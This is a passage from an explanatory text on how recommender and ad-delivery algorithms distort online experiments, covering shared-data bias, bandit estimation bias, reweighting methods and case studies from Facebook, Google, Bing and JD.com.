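Liz DeAngelis of Brainlabs makes a similar argument in the post that Rijo covers. If Meta keeps adjusting an ad without reporting exactly what it changed, she writes, "we might know that performance improved without knowing what actually improved it". The post is an opinion column with no campaign data, but the problem follows from how the tools work. DeAngelis still thinks the tools are worth trying on a small, defined part of a campaign with a clear comparison.

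Better reporting would solve part of the problem. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds individual performance data for ad creative* that in October 2026 Meta added a breakdown of results by individual ad elements, with some limitations. A record of which elements ran, and how often, would help the landscaper avoid confusing the original ad with a generated version. But it would not show which element caused the better result, because the system also chooses who sees each version.

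### The feed that changed during an election

A dispute over a Facebook experiment shows how a platform's changes can affect research outside advertising. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied the Facebook feed around the 2020 US presidential election. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen group of users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept Facebook's usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts.

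The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Guess and colleagues concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of problems such as growing political polarization.

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the algorithmic feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. It called these emergency changes "break-glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the measures changed the control group's feed, so readers could wrongly credit Facebook's ordinary algorithm with the result.

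To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. They classified news sources using accuracy ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower while the emergency measures could have been in effect, from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021. They found similar results with another rating service.

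We can roughly estimate the effect on the experiment by setting the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100, which makes the algorithmic feed's share 59. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them. The ordinary algorithm would then have reduced untrustworthy content by 22% instead of 41%. But the measures could have applied for only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and allowing for that makes the estimated reduction about 32%.

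By this calculation, the emergency measures account for between a fifth and a half of the reduction, and the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The calculation is rough because the two studies measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted views of widely shared news links. Bagchi and colleagues also had no control group, so other events could have affected their 24% figure. They note that if election misinformation surged in those months, the effect of the measures may have been larger than they estimated.

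The random assignment still worked, so Guess and colleagues validly compared the chronological feed with the algorithmic feed that Facebook was running that fall. The dispute is about whether the result applies to the algorithm at other times. In the original article, they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. This answers part of the objection, but readers would not learn from it that the ranking system had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later criticism of Meta's research collaborations, says that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

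The experiment's own data allow a cleaner check than the outside data. If the emergency measures caused much of the difference, the gap between the two randomly assigned groups should have been smaller before November 3 and widened after it. Bagchi and colleagues could not date the changes more precisely, because the public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Guess and colleagues registered their plans before the experiment began, but platforms do not routinely register changes to their algorithms. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, a company that knows researchers are studying its algorithm could change it to look better, and outsiders might not find out.

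## When both arms train the same model

In the earlier example with identical ads, the two arms diverged because the algorithm learned from each one separately. Learning from both arms together causes a different error, which matters most when a company tests the algorithms themselves. Suppose a video app tests whether to replace its old recommender by giving half its users a new one and comparing how much the two groups watch. Every user sees the recommendations of their own arm, so divergent delivery isn't a problem. But both recommenders keep learning during the test, usually from the same pool of records.

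### The no-interference assumption

A randomized experiment normally assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's outcome. This is reasonable for a headache pill but fails for many vaccines, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect people in the control group. This no-interference assumption is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, which also requires that a treatment have no hidden versions.

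A shared pool of records violates both requirements. Suppose a user in the new arm watches a recent video to the end. The app adds this to its records and retrains both recommenders overnight. The next day, the old recommender suggests the video to someone in the old arm, who would otherwise never have seen it. That person's outcome depends on the first user's assignment. The treatment has changed too, because an old recommender trained on both arms' records is a different product from one trained only on its own arm's records.

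This is shared-data bias, which the literature calls symbiosis bias. Jeunen (2023) gave an early warning in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, arguing that experimenters cannot guarantee that competing models don't affect each other, because the models typically learn from pooled data.

### Two outcomes that the test never observes

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, define what the company needs to know as a difference between two outcomes:

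outcome if everyone used the new algorithm, trained on the data this would produce − outcome if everyone used the old algorithm, trained on the data this would produce

In an ordinary experiment, researchers observe one of the two relevant outcomes for each person. Here they observe neither, because the new and old algorithms are trained on data from both arms.

In an invented example, users watch 30% of suggestions when everyone uses the old recommender. The new recommender suggests recent videos more often. Some of them are bad, which lowers the share watched by 1 percentage point. But its records can also be used to identify the good ones, and training a recommender on a full set of these records raises the share by 3 points. If everyone used the new recommender, users would therefore watch 32% of its suggestions.

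In an A/B test with an even split, the pool contains half as many of these useful records, so suppose they add 1.5 points. Both recommenders learn from the pool, so both arms gain 1.5 points, but only the new arm loses points by showing the duds.

| | Old recommender | New recommender | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each used by everyone | 30% | 32% | +2 points |
| A/B test with shared records | 31.5% | 30.5% | −1 point |

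The company would reject the better recommender. A larger test would make the company more confident in this mistake, because the error does not depend on sample size.

Brennan and colleagues derive the general rule in a simple model. If both algorithms can use the records equally well, the test is biased toward the one that produces less useful records. But algorithms often differ in how well they can use the records. One that recommends videos at random, for instance, gains nothing from any records, while its rival may learn a lot from the random choices. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, the worst ordinary tests overstated the rate at which users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

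### Which side the shared pool helps

Most tests start by giving a new algorithm only a small share of users, so both algorithms learn mainly from data the old one produced. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) that this usually favors the old algorithm. They describe a thumbnail redesign that, in two separate rounds, made no significant difference in tests but appeared beneficial after launch. Changes to ranking algorithms also looked better after launch than before.

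They give no figures for these cases, and a comparison made after launch may reflect other changes. In the thumbnail case, shared records may be only part of the explanation, since creators may have redesigned their thumbnails once everyone could see the new format. The cases are a reason to suspect that small tests underrate new algorithms, but they don't isolate the effect of the training data.

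The shared pool can also favor the new algorithm. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) simulated a test between an algorithm that uses one fact about each user and another that uses two. Sharing records harmed the simpler algorithm throughout the test.

To see why, suppose 20% of an app's users are gardeners. A gardening video appeals to 50% of gardeners and 5% of everyone else, while a comedy video appeals to 18% of each group. The new algorithm can identify gardeners and shows the gardening video only to them. The old one can't, so it should show everyone the comedy. But in the new algorithm's records, half the people who were shown the gardening video watched it. The old algorithm can't tell that they were gardeners, so it starts showing the video to everyone, and only 14% of its users watch.

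The old algorithm keeps making the mistake despite its own failures, because with arms of equal size the gardening video's success rate in the pooled records settles at 20%, still above the comedy's 18%. The new algorithm succeeds 24.4% of the time and the old one 14%, so the test shows an advantage of 10.4 points. The true advantage over an old algorithm running alone is 6.4 points.

### A test that randomized countries

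The best field evidence of shared-data bias comes from a global recommender system with millions of users. Brennan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, analyzed a test with a 25% treatment level that randomly assigned whole countries instead of individual users. The recommender boosted recently published content only in the treated countries.

The researchers measured each control country's exposure to the treatment by how much its users engaged with the same content as users in treated countries. Control countries with more overlap shifted further toward recent content, as expected if records from the treated countries were influencing recommendations elsewhere. Among treated countries, the correlation between exposure and the shift was near zero, perhaps because the boost already gave their users the recent content that the model would have recommended based on other countries'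 records.

Brennan and colleagues chart these estimates, scaled so that the average treated country's outcome is 1, but do not give the slopes as numbers. The result therefore supports the direction of the bias but does not show how much it would have distorted an ordinary test. When the control group also shifts toward recent content, the boost looks less powerful than it is.

The researchers say their comparison of each country before and during the test is not fully rigorous. Countries with a lot of overlap might have been moving toward recent content anyway. The near-zero correlation in treated countries is some evidence against this, because such a trend should have appeared there too. Creators might also have published more when the boost began, and their new videos would have reached countries with similar tastes even if the recommender had learned nothing from the treated countries.

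### Separate records

The obvious fix is to train each algorithm only on data from its own arm. This would solve the problem completely in the gardening example, and it also worked in Merkov and colleagues' simulation. But each algorithm then has less data to learn from than it would after a launch, which may hurt one more than the other.

In the earlier 30% and 32% example, the new recommender would have only half as many useful records to learn from, so they would add 1.5 points instead of 3. Subtracting 1 point for the duds would leave a measured advantage of 0.5 points instead of the true 2. This assumes that having less data otherwise hurts both recommenders equally. The new recommender would still win the test, but the company might think the improvement too small to bother with.

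Unequal arms make this worse, because an algorithm that serves 1% of users has very little data to learn from. The company can instead compare two equally small arms and leave everyone else on the old algorithm, outside the comparison. This is fairer, but both algorithms then learn from far less data than either would after launch. Keeping separate records also requires training and storing separate models, which is expensive for a company that runs many tests at once.

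A company could switch all its users back and forth between the two algorithms instead of dividing them into groups. But someone might see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the other, and demand may change between periods.

### Clusters of users and split catalogs

Another approach is to assign groups of similar users to the same arm, as the country test did. If users' recommendations depend mostly on records from their own group, few useful records cross between the arms. If 20% of the benefit from records crossed between groups, the error in the example would shrink from 3 points to 0.6, and the test would show an advantage of 1.4 points.

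Randomizing clusters instead of individual users makes the estimates less precise. Assigning 100 countries at random is closer to running a test on 100 subjects than on millions, because countries differ in language, income and much else. The method also depends on finding good clusters, and Brennan and colleagues had to use viewing histories to approximate the links between users.

A third design splits both users and content. Users in the new arm see only a random half of the videos, and users in the old arm see only the other half, so neither arm's viewers produce records about the other arm's videos. The number of viewers per video stays the same, since half the users share half the catalog. But each algorithm has fewer videos to choose from, which may put an algorithm that is good at finding obscure ones at a disadvantage.

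In most of Brennan and colleagues' simulations, splitting users and content together reduced the error most and clustering reduced it least. But the other two designs sometimes introduced a new error in the opposite direction, and clustering did not. The ranking changed with the algorithms and with how neatly users' tastes divided into clusters, so it doesn't apply generally.

### Weighted training

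Separate training throws away useful data when the two algorithms mostly recommend the same things. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes keeping all the records but giving them different weights for each algorithm. An extra model estimates the probability that a record like this one came from the new arm. The weights are:

- for training the new algorithm: probability that the record came from the new arm ÷ share of users in the new arm
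- for training the old algorithm: probability that the record came from the old arm ÷ share of users in the old arm

Suppose each arm has half the users and produces 100 records. The new algorithm's arm produces 60 records of long videos and 40 of short ones, and the old algorithm's arm produces 40 long and 60 short, so the pool has 100 of each. When the new algorithm is trained, each long video gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 and each short one gets 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The weighted pool then has 120 long and 80 short videos, the same 60-40 mix that the new algorithm produces on its own, but it draws on all 200 records. If both algorithms recommended the same mix, every weight would be 1, and if their recommendations didn't overlap at all, the method would amount to separate training.

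Si tested the method in simulated experiments with 1.28 million users each. Each arm's recommender scored videos by adding the predicted viewing time to a multiple of the predicted chance that the user would finish. The multiple was 10 in one arm and 9 in the other. The table shows errors, in percentage points, in the estimated effect on the share of short videos over 100 repetitions. In the last column, both arms used the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false alarm.

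| Training method | Average error, half of users in new arm | Typical spread between repetitions | Average error, one-fifth of users in new arm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared records | +1.8 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 4% |
| No retraining during the test | +1.1 | 0.1 | +1.3 | 6% |
| Separate records | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted records | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 45% |

Weighting nearly removed the average error, even with a small new arm. But both repairs produced many more false alarms than the intended 5%. As with the two identical ads, chance differences in early data make the arms diverge, and the usual standard error doesn't account for this. That standard error was 0.1 points here, while the actual spread with separate records was 1.5 points.

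The false-alarm rates were lower for other outcomes. For viewing time, they were 65% with separate records and 9% with weighting. A company that uses either method should still take its margin of error from repeated A/A tests.

### Filtering the rival's records

A newer method for ad bidding filters records instead of weighting them. Advertisers often buy ad space through companies whose models choose an ad and a bid for each auction. A model gets a record of a user's response only if its bid wins, so a model that bids high collects data from auctions that a lower-bidding model would have lost. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) lets a model learn from the other model's records only when the two models would have made similar enough choices of ad and bid.

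They tried this in live auctions at the advertising company Dable. First they gave a new model all the traffic for two days, to produce a reference version free of the old model's data. They then ran the old and new models together for two days, trained four more versions on the resulting data, and compared all five versions for three days. The aim was for the four versions to match the reference, whether or not its results were good.

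The reference paid 19.58 per click in local currency. The version trained on all the records paid 9.73, and the version trained only on the new model's records paid 10.74. A version that excluded records where the old model had bid more than the new one would have paid 20.02, almost the same as the reference.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test covered one advertiser on one exchange, and the 95% confidence interval for the reference alone ran from 13.33 to 32.16. The best filter also differed in the researchers' simulation, where agreement about the ad mattered much more than agreement about the bid, so other companies can't copy the filter from the live test. To find their own the same way, they would first have to give the new model all their traffic, which most companies run a small test to avoid. Oh and colleagues leave open whether there is a way around this.

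### How a greedy algorithm wins the test

All these repairs have drawbacks, so a company may settle for knowing which algorithm is better, even if it can't tell by how much. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) work out when a test with shared records correctly identifies the better algorithm. They study bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown success rates. These algorithms must balance exploiting the option that looks best so far against exploring others that might be better.

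In a simple example, an app has two videos. An old video has a long record showing that 50% of users like it. A new video has no record, but 60% of users would like it. A greedy algorithm always shows the video with the better record so far. It starts with the new video, continues if the records are tied, and switches to the old one if the new video's average falls below 50%. After switching, it collects no more data on the new video, so the low average never gets corrected.

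The new video's average falls below 50% as soon as it has more failures than successes. The probability that this ever happens is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, by a standard result about random walks. In the long run, the greedy algorithm therefore pleases ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 50% = 53.3% of users on average.

A light explorer shows the better-looking video to 90% of its users and the other video to 10%. It eventually learns that the new video is better, and then pleases 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% of its users. A heavy explorer, which shows the worse-looking video to 40% of its users, pleases 56%. The table compares these results with those from tests against the light explorer in which both algorithms learn from the same records.

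| Algorithm | Users pleased when it runs alone | Users pleased in a shared test against the light explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.3% | 60% |
| Light explorer | 59% | 59% |
| Heavy explorer | 56% | 56% |

The greedy algorithm is the worst of the three on its own, but it beats the light explorer in the test. The explorer keeps trying both videos, so the shared records eventually show that the new one is better. The greedy algorithm then shows the new video to everyone without doing any exploring of its own. As a result, it leads by 1 point in the test even though it is actually 5.7 points worse.

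The heavy explorer still loses, correctly, because it keeps showing people the worse video even when the arms share data.

Li and colleagues prove the same pattern for any number of options. They measure performance by regret, the total loss compared with always choosing the best option. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with either of two standard exploring algorithms, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. The greedy algorithm wins the shared test on average, and running the test longer doesn't change this. When both algorithms come from these exploring families, the one that explores too much loses both alone and in the shared test.

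The test goes wrong when the worse algorithm does badly alone because it explores too little, since data from the other algorithm can make up for this. That happened in the first example in this section, with the 30% and 32% recommenders. The old algorithm explored too little, and the other lost when it should have won, even though it explored a useful amount. The example therefore doesn't contradict the second result.

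The theory assumes that all users have the same tastes, but shared data matters less when recommendations are highly personal, as Li and colleagues note. It also compares algorithms that each start with no records. In practice, a greedy algorithm that won a test would inherit the pooled records and do well at first. In the example, its problems would begin when the app added another new video, because no explorer would be left to try it. The theory therefore fits news and video services, which constantly add items, better than services with a fixed catalog.

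### Raising the treatment share in steps

Li and colleagues propose a warning sign that can be checked with shared records, without separate training. Companies often introduce a new algorithm gradually, raising its share of users in steps. If the algorithm that leads in the test is better, giving it more users should improve the average outcome across both arms. If the average falls instead, the leading algorithm may have been relying on the other algorithm's exploration.

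Comparing the two arms at each step would miss this. In the researchers' simulation of a greedy algorithm against an explorer, the greedy algorithm did better at every share they tested. The problem appeared only in the overall result, which got sharply worse when the greedy algorithm's share reached about 96%.

That is very late for a warning. In the two-video example, the long-run overall average is 59.5% when the greedy algorithm has half the users and 59.9% when it has 90%. It falls to 53.3% only when the explorer is gone. With a limited number of users, it falls somewhat earlier. If 1,000 people use the app before the next new video arrives and the greedy algorithm has 99% of them, the explorer has 10 users and will try the worse-looking video about once. With a million people, the explorer will try that video about 1,000 times, which is plenty, and the average will still be high. A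 company that stops at an even split, as many tests do, would probably see no warning.

Records that carry over from one step to the next can delay the warning further, because the greedy algorithm can still use data collected when the explorer had more users. Li and colleagues' analysis leaves out this effect because each step starts with an empty pool.

The overall average can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a holiday, because each step happens at a different time. Running different shares in different countries at the same time would avoid this, but the company would again have only a few countries to compare. Li and colleagues suspect that no experimental procedure can pick the better algorithm in every case, though they haven't proved it.

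## Estimating effects from data the algorithm chose to collect

The bandit algorithms in the last section were the products being tested, and Li and colleagues found that one could win by free-riding on the other's exploration. A company can also use a bandit to run a test. An ordinary A/B test keeps dividing traffic evenly even after one ad has fallen far behind, while a bandit shifts traffic toward the ad that looks better, so fewer people see the weak one. But early results then affect which data the test collects later, which can make ordinary averages wrong even if every ad reaches the same mix of people.

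Three bandit rules are common:

- **Epsilon-greedy** shows the best-looking option most of the time and a random option the rest of the time.
- **Upper confidence bound (UCB)** adds a bonus to each option's average, with a larger bonus for options that have had few tries, and picks the highest total.
- **Thompson sampling** picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

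### Why an average can come out too low

Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the algorithm tries it a second time only if the first try succeeds. Half of all runs end with one failure, for an average of 0. A quarter have a success and then a failure, for an average of 0.5, and a quarter have two successes, for an average of 1. The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5.

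A successful first try is followed by a second, which tends to pull the average back down, while a failed first try ends the run and leaves the average at 0. The individual tries are not biased, since in 1,000 runs we would expect 750 successes in 1,500 tries, which is exactly half. But the short runs are the ones that went badly, so calculating an average for each run introduces an error, and an advertiser usually has only one run to average.

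Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under many common bandit rules, the average result for each option is, in expectation, at or below the option's true value. The theorem has two conditions. First, better past results for an option must never make the algorithm less likely to choose it, if all else is equal. Second, when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks.

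The bias can be large in short tests. In simulations with 8 to 40 observations, Nie and colleagues recorded biases of −0.25 to −0.37, at least as large as the gaps between neighboring options, which were at most 0.25. Estimates from a purely greedy algorithm were still biased by about −0.2 after 1,000 observations, because the algorithm rarely returns to an option that started badly. With epsilon-greedy, the bias nearly vanished in long runs.

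### When it comes out too high

The theorem applies when the analyst chooses both the option and the test's end time in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, warn that it could falsely reassure practitioners. If an analyst keeps trying the 50% option until its first success and then stops, its expected average is 0.69. Choosing the option with the best result also biases the estimate upward. If two 50% options get one try each and the analyst reports the better result, the expected figure is 0.75.

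A real test can combine all three effects. Shin and colleagues prove that for one well-known algorithm, which stops when it has found a likely winner, the winner's average is too high on balance. A landscaper who uses such a tool should expect the winning ad to do somewhat worse in the later campaign than in the test. A leaderboard that tests promising AI models more often can have the same errors.

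### Weighting by allocation probability

If the algorithm makes random choices with known probabilities, an analyst can remove the bias from adaptive sampling. The allocation probability is the chance, just before each opportunity, that the algorithm will try the option. The estimate for that opportunity is:

- outcome ÷ allocation probability, if the algorithm tries the option
- 0, if it does not

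The algorithm tries an option with allocation probability p, and the option's true success rate is μ. When it does try the option, the estimate averages μ ÷ p, so the overall expected value is p × (μ ÷ p) = μ. This holds even if past results influence p, as long as the algorithm sets p before the new outcome occurs.

This does not work in the example so far, because p is zero after a failure. Suppose the algorithm still tries the option again after every success, but now also after 20% of failures.

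| First try | Second try | Chance | Ordinary average | Weighted estimate for second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Success | Failure | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | 5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Failure | Failure | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | None | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The expected ordinary average is 0.40, which is still too low. The weighted estimate counts each second try after a failure five times, to make up for the four in five that the algorithm skipped, so its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.5.

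The analyst can average this with the first try, whose expected value is also 0.5, by adding the two and dividing by two, the number of opportunities. Dividing by the number of actual tries would bring back the bias, because that number depends on luck.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. After a failure, the weighted estimate is 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Its variance is μ ÷ p − μ², which is 0.25 when p is 100%, 2.25 when p is 20%, and 49.75 when p is 1%. At 1%, the analyst needs about 200 times as many opportunities to match the precision at 100%. In Nie and colleagues' short epsilon-greedy simulations, weighting removed the bias but gave 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of ordinary averages.

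The analyst can reduce the noise by starting with a guess for every opportunity and weighting only the guess's error. With a guess of 0.5, the estimate after a failure is 0.5 if the algorithm skips the option, 3 if it tries the option and succeeds, and −2 if it tries and fails. The expected value is still 0.5, but the variance falls from 2.25 to 1.25. A poor guess reduces the noise less, or adds to it, but does not cause bias.

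Weighting can't help when a person has zero probability of seeing an option. If a platform never shows the sustainability ad to craft hobbyists, the landscaper has no data on how they respond to it. Assuming that they respond like everyone else would be a guess. Statisticians use the term overlap for the requirement that every option being compared has some chance of reaching every kind of person.

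### Confidence intervals

The usual margin of error can still be wrong after the bias is removed. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two identical options. Each gets half the traffic for the first half of the test, and the one with the higher average then gets 90%. If the first option starts well, its later outcomes get small weights and its weighted estimate is precise. If it starts badly, each later outcome counts ten times and the standard error is about twice as large. Over many repetitions, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, but the usual 95% interval assumes a single bell curve.

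Their remedy is a second set of weights. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies each opportunity's estimate by the square root of its allocation probability, p, and divides the total by the sum of those square roots. The variance of a single estimate is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ p, and multiplying the estimate by √p multiplies its variance by p, so every opportunity contributes about the same variance whatever the algorithm chose. The weighting adds a small bias, which disappears as the test grows.

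Hadad and colleagues tested the method in simulations with three options and up to 100,000 observations. Their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even for an option with only about 50 observations. Ordinary intervals failed to contain it far too often when the options were equal or nearly equal. The method requires an end date fixed in advance and known allocation probabilities that never reach zero or shrink too fast.

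An advertiser who wants to check results every day could instead use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that remain valid no matter when the test stops. This works with any allocation rule, and the analyst doesn't need to know the allocation probabilities. But it requires a limit on how large or variable outcomes can be, which clicks meet because each is 0 or 1.

Data from some bandit algorithms need little or no correction. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, find that ordinary confidence intervals still work if the algorithm commits to the leading option after a very small part of a long test, but not if it does so halfway through. Under standard Thompson sampling, these intervals can fail when several options tie for best, because the share of traffic each one gets never converges to a fixed value. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism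 Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, prove that somewhat more exploration fixes this and reduces performance only slightly.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the bias under a standard UCB rule and warn that it can seriously distort results when the best options tie. But for two options that each succeed half the time, their formula gives a bias small enough for an advertiser to ignore. It is about 0.07 standard errors after 1,000 tries and shrinks very slowly, to about 0.05 after a million.

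These results assume that the options' success rates stay the same and don't depend on who the user is. Algorithms that tailor choices to each user are harder to analyze, but *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extended reweighted intervals to them. However, according to *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), one popular algorithm may never settle on a stable policy if its model of users is wrong, which can undermine the later analysis.

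An advertiser who plans to leave the bandit running may care more about the bandit's overall performance than about any one option. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and Khamaru, 2026) fits a simulator to the collected data and uses it to estimate a bandit's average reward, with a confidence interval.

Researchers do not always check these properties. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health studies. Among the studies where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 evaluated the chance of detecting a real effect, but only 8 of 35 evaluated bias and 5 of 12 checked how often their intervals contained the true value.

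### Judging a new policy from old logs

The same weights can answer a more ambitious question: how would a different policy have performed on the traffic that an old policy handled? For each record, the weight is:

chance of this choice under the new policy ÷ chance of this choice under the old policy

Suppose the old policy showed nature lovers the sustainability ad 80% of the time and the aesthetics ad 20%. Out of 1,000 showings, the first ad produced eight leads and the second produced one. A new policy would show each ad half the time. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, so the landscaper could estimate, without running the new policy, that it would produce 8 × 0.625 + 1 × 2.5 = 7.5 leads.

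The founding case in advertising comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) first show that logs can be misleading when nothing has been randomized. On 4,000 pages, users clicked the second ad more often when Bing predicted many clicks on the top ad (7.5% against 6.2%). But when they split the pages by how many clicks Bing predicted for the second ad, the pattern reversed in both groups. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and other hidden factors could reverse the pattern again.

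The researchers therefore randomly varied the minimum score, called a reserve, that an ad needs to appear above Bing's search results instead of beside them. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves on each of 22 million pages by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers could then reweight these pages to estimate what would have happened with higher or lower reserves.

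A test of the method lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate random set of pages. The number of ads above the results, the clicks and the revenue all closely matched the estimates. The randomness itself slightly increased the number of ads above the results but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

A few records with huge weights can dominate such an estimate. Bottou and colleagues drop records above a maximum weight and calculate the most that this could change the estimate. The result has two margins of error. One comes from having too few records, and more data from the same experiment reduces it. The other comes from too little exploration, and only trying a wider range of choices reduces it substantially. In the Bing data, this second margin grew sharply for reserves outside the range the experiment had explored.

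They narrowed that margin by using what they knew about the system. Many different reserves produce the same page, and users can't respond to a difference they can't see. Weighting by the probability of the page, rather than of the exact reserve, gave accurate estimates over a wider range.

The estimates describe what would have happened in those five weeks if users and advertisers had not reacted to the new policy. But advertisers might change their bids, and users who saw too many poor ads might learn to ignore them. The method is therefore better for screening ideas than for predicting the long-term effect of a major change.

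### A bandit for comparing ads

*Comparison Lift* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit-based testing tool that JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, opened to all its advertisers in May 2019. An advertiser enters up to five ads and five audiences. The audiences may overlap, so the system divides users into separate groups and estimates each ad's click rate in each group. Thompson sampling picks an ad when a user arrives, and the system updates its estimates about every ten minutes. When one combination of ad and audience has more than a 90% probability of being the best, the system notifies the advertiser.

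The tool's main guarantee is the probability that the leading combination is the best. This Bayesian probability depends on the data and a statistical model, not on when the advertiser looks, so checking early doesn't invalidate it. But many advertisers also stop early. On average, they ended tests when the leading combination had a 73.7% probability of being the best. If those probabilities are accurate, about a quarter of the leaders were not the best choice.

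The model also assumes that click rates stay constant during a test, which lasts about five days on average. Suppose two ads both get clicks from 2% of viewers on weekdays and 4% on weekends. Each ad gets 5,000 weekday views. By chance, ad A is slightly ahead on Friday, so the bandit gives it 9,000 of the 10,000 weekend views. Ad A's overall click rate is then about 3.3% and ad B's is 2.3%, although the ads are equally good. Dividing each click by the probability that its ad was shown at the time, then averaging over all 20,000 views, gives 3% for both.

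By June 2020, advertisers had run 1,547 tests. Geng and colleagues estimate that the winning combination had, on average, a 46% higher click rate than one picked at random from the combinations tested. They also estimate that the bandit produced 27% more clicks during tests than an even split would have.

Both figures are probably too high. The researchers included only tests in which a combination had passed 90%, which favors tests where the winner was lucky. Some combinations had as few as 1,000 impressions, which at a true click rate of 2% gives a standard error of more than a fifth of that rate. The 27% figure also comes from simulating an even split with the losing ads' measured click rates. If the bandit's sampling made those rates too low, the simulated split looks worse than a real one would have been.

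The tool may not isolate the effect of an ad's content either. The ad that the bandit picks still has to win an auction, so divergent delivery remains possible, although JD.com requires equal bids and turns off automated bidding. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the auction complicates the analysis and say they are still working on a solution.

### What a platform would have to record and disclose

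Allocation probabilities could solve the problem of hidden types from the Words and Numbers example without the advertiser having to learn who is a Poet. The platform showed Numbers to 8.7% of eligible Poets and 37% of eligible Quants. If it attached the right probability to each viewer's record, an analyst could weight each viewer by one divided by that probability. The 520 Poets who saw Numbers would then count as 6,000 and the 1,480 Quants as 4,000, which restores the original 60-40 mix. With the same correction for Words, the Simpson's reversal disappears and Words wins by 0.032, as it should.

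For each opportunity to show an ad in a test, the platform would need to record:

- which ad the user was eligible for, and whether the user saw it
- the probability of showing it at that moment, under the version of the model then in use
- whether the user later clicked or converted

The platform would not have to reveal its formula or its data about users. It could publish only weighted totals and the figures needed to calculate a margin of error. Outsiders could partly check these totals, because the weights of an ad's viewers should add up to roughly the number of opportunities (10,000 in this example). But to judge a new targeting policy, they would also need the information about users that the policy depends on.

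Keeping records is not enough, because an auction that always picks the highest score has no randomness. In the earlier auction for the nature lover, the running shoe ad scored 12 cents, so the sustainability ad (20 cents) was certain to beat it and the aesthetics ad (8 cents) was certain to lose to it. There was therefore no overlap. The platform would have to add randomness, as Bing did. If it multiplied the landscaper's scores by random numbers like Bing's, the sustainability ad would win about 94% of the time and the aesthetics ad about 7%. Some users would then see a less suitable ad, and the platform could lose some revenue.

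Advertisers can't do any of this themselves, because they aren't given the probability of showing an ad to a given user and can't reconstruct it from outside. Meta's breakdowns by age, gender and location don't include these probabilities. Neither do JD.com's reports, which list click rates, intervals, the probability that each option is best, impressions and costs. Confidence sequences don't require the allocation probabilities, but they only correct for the algorithm's choice of when to try each ad, not for differences in who saw it.

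## Comparing AI models on traffic the system assigns

Advertisers don't know the probabilities behind an ad's delivery. A company that runs a chatbot could record the probability that each request goes to a given language model, the AI system that writes the answer, because its own software makes that choice. The company can also read every request and send a copy to another model. These advantages help but don't guarantee a fair comparison.

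### When the stronger model gets the harder requests

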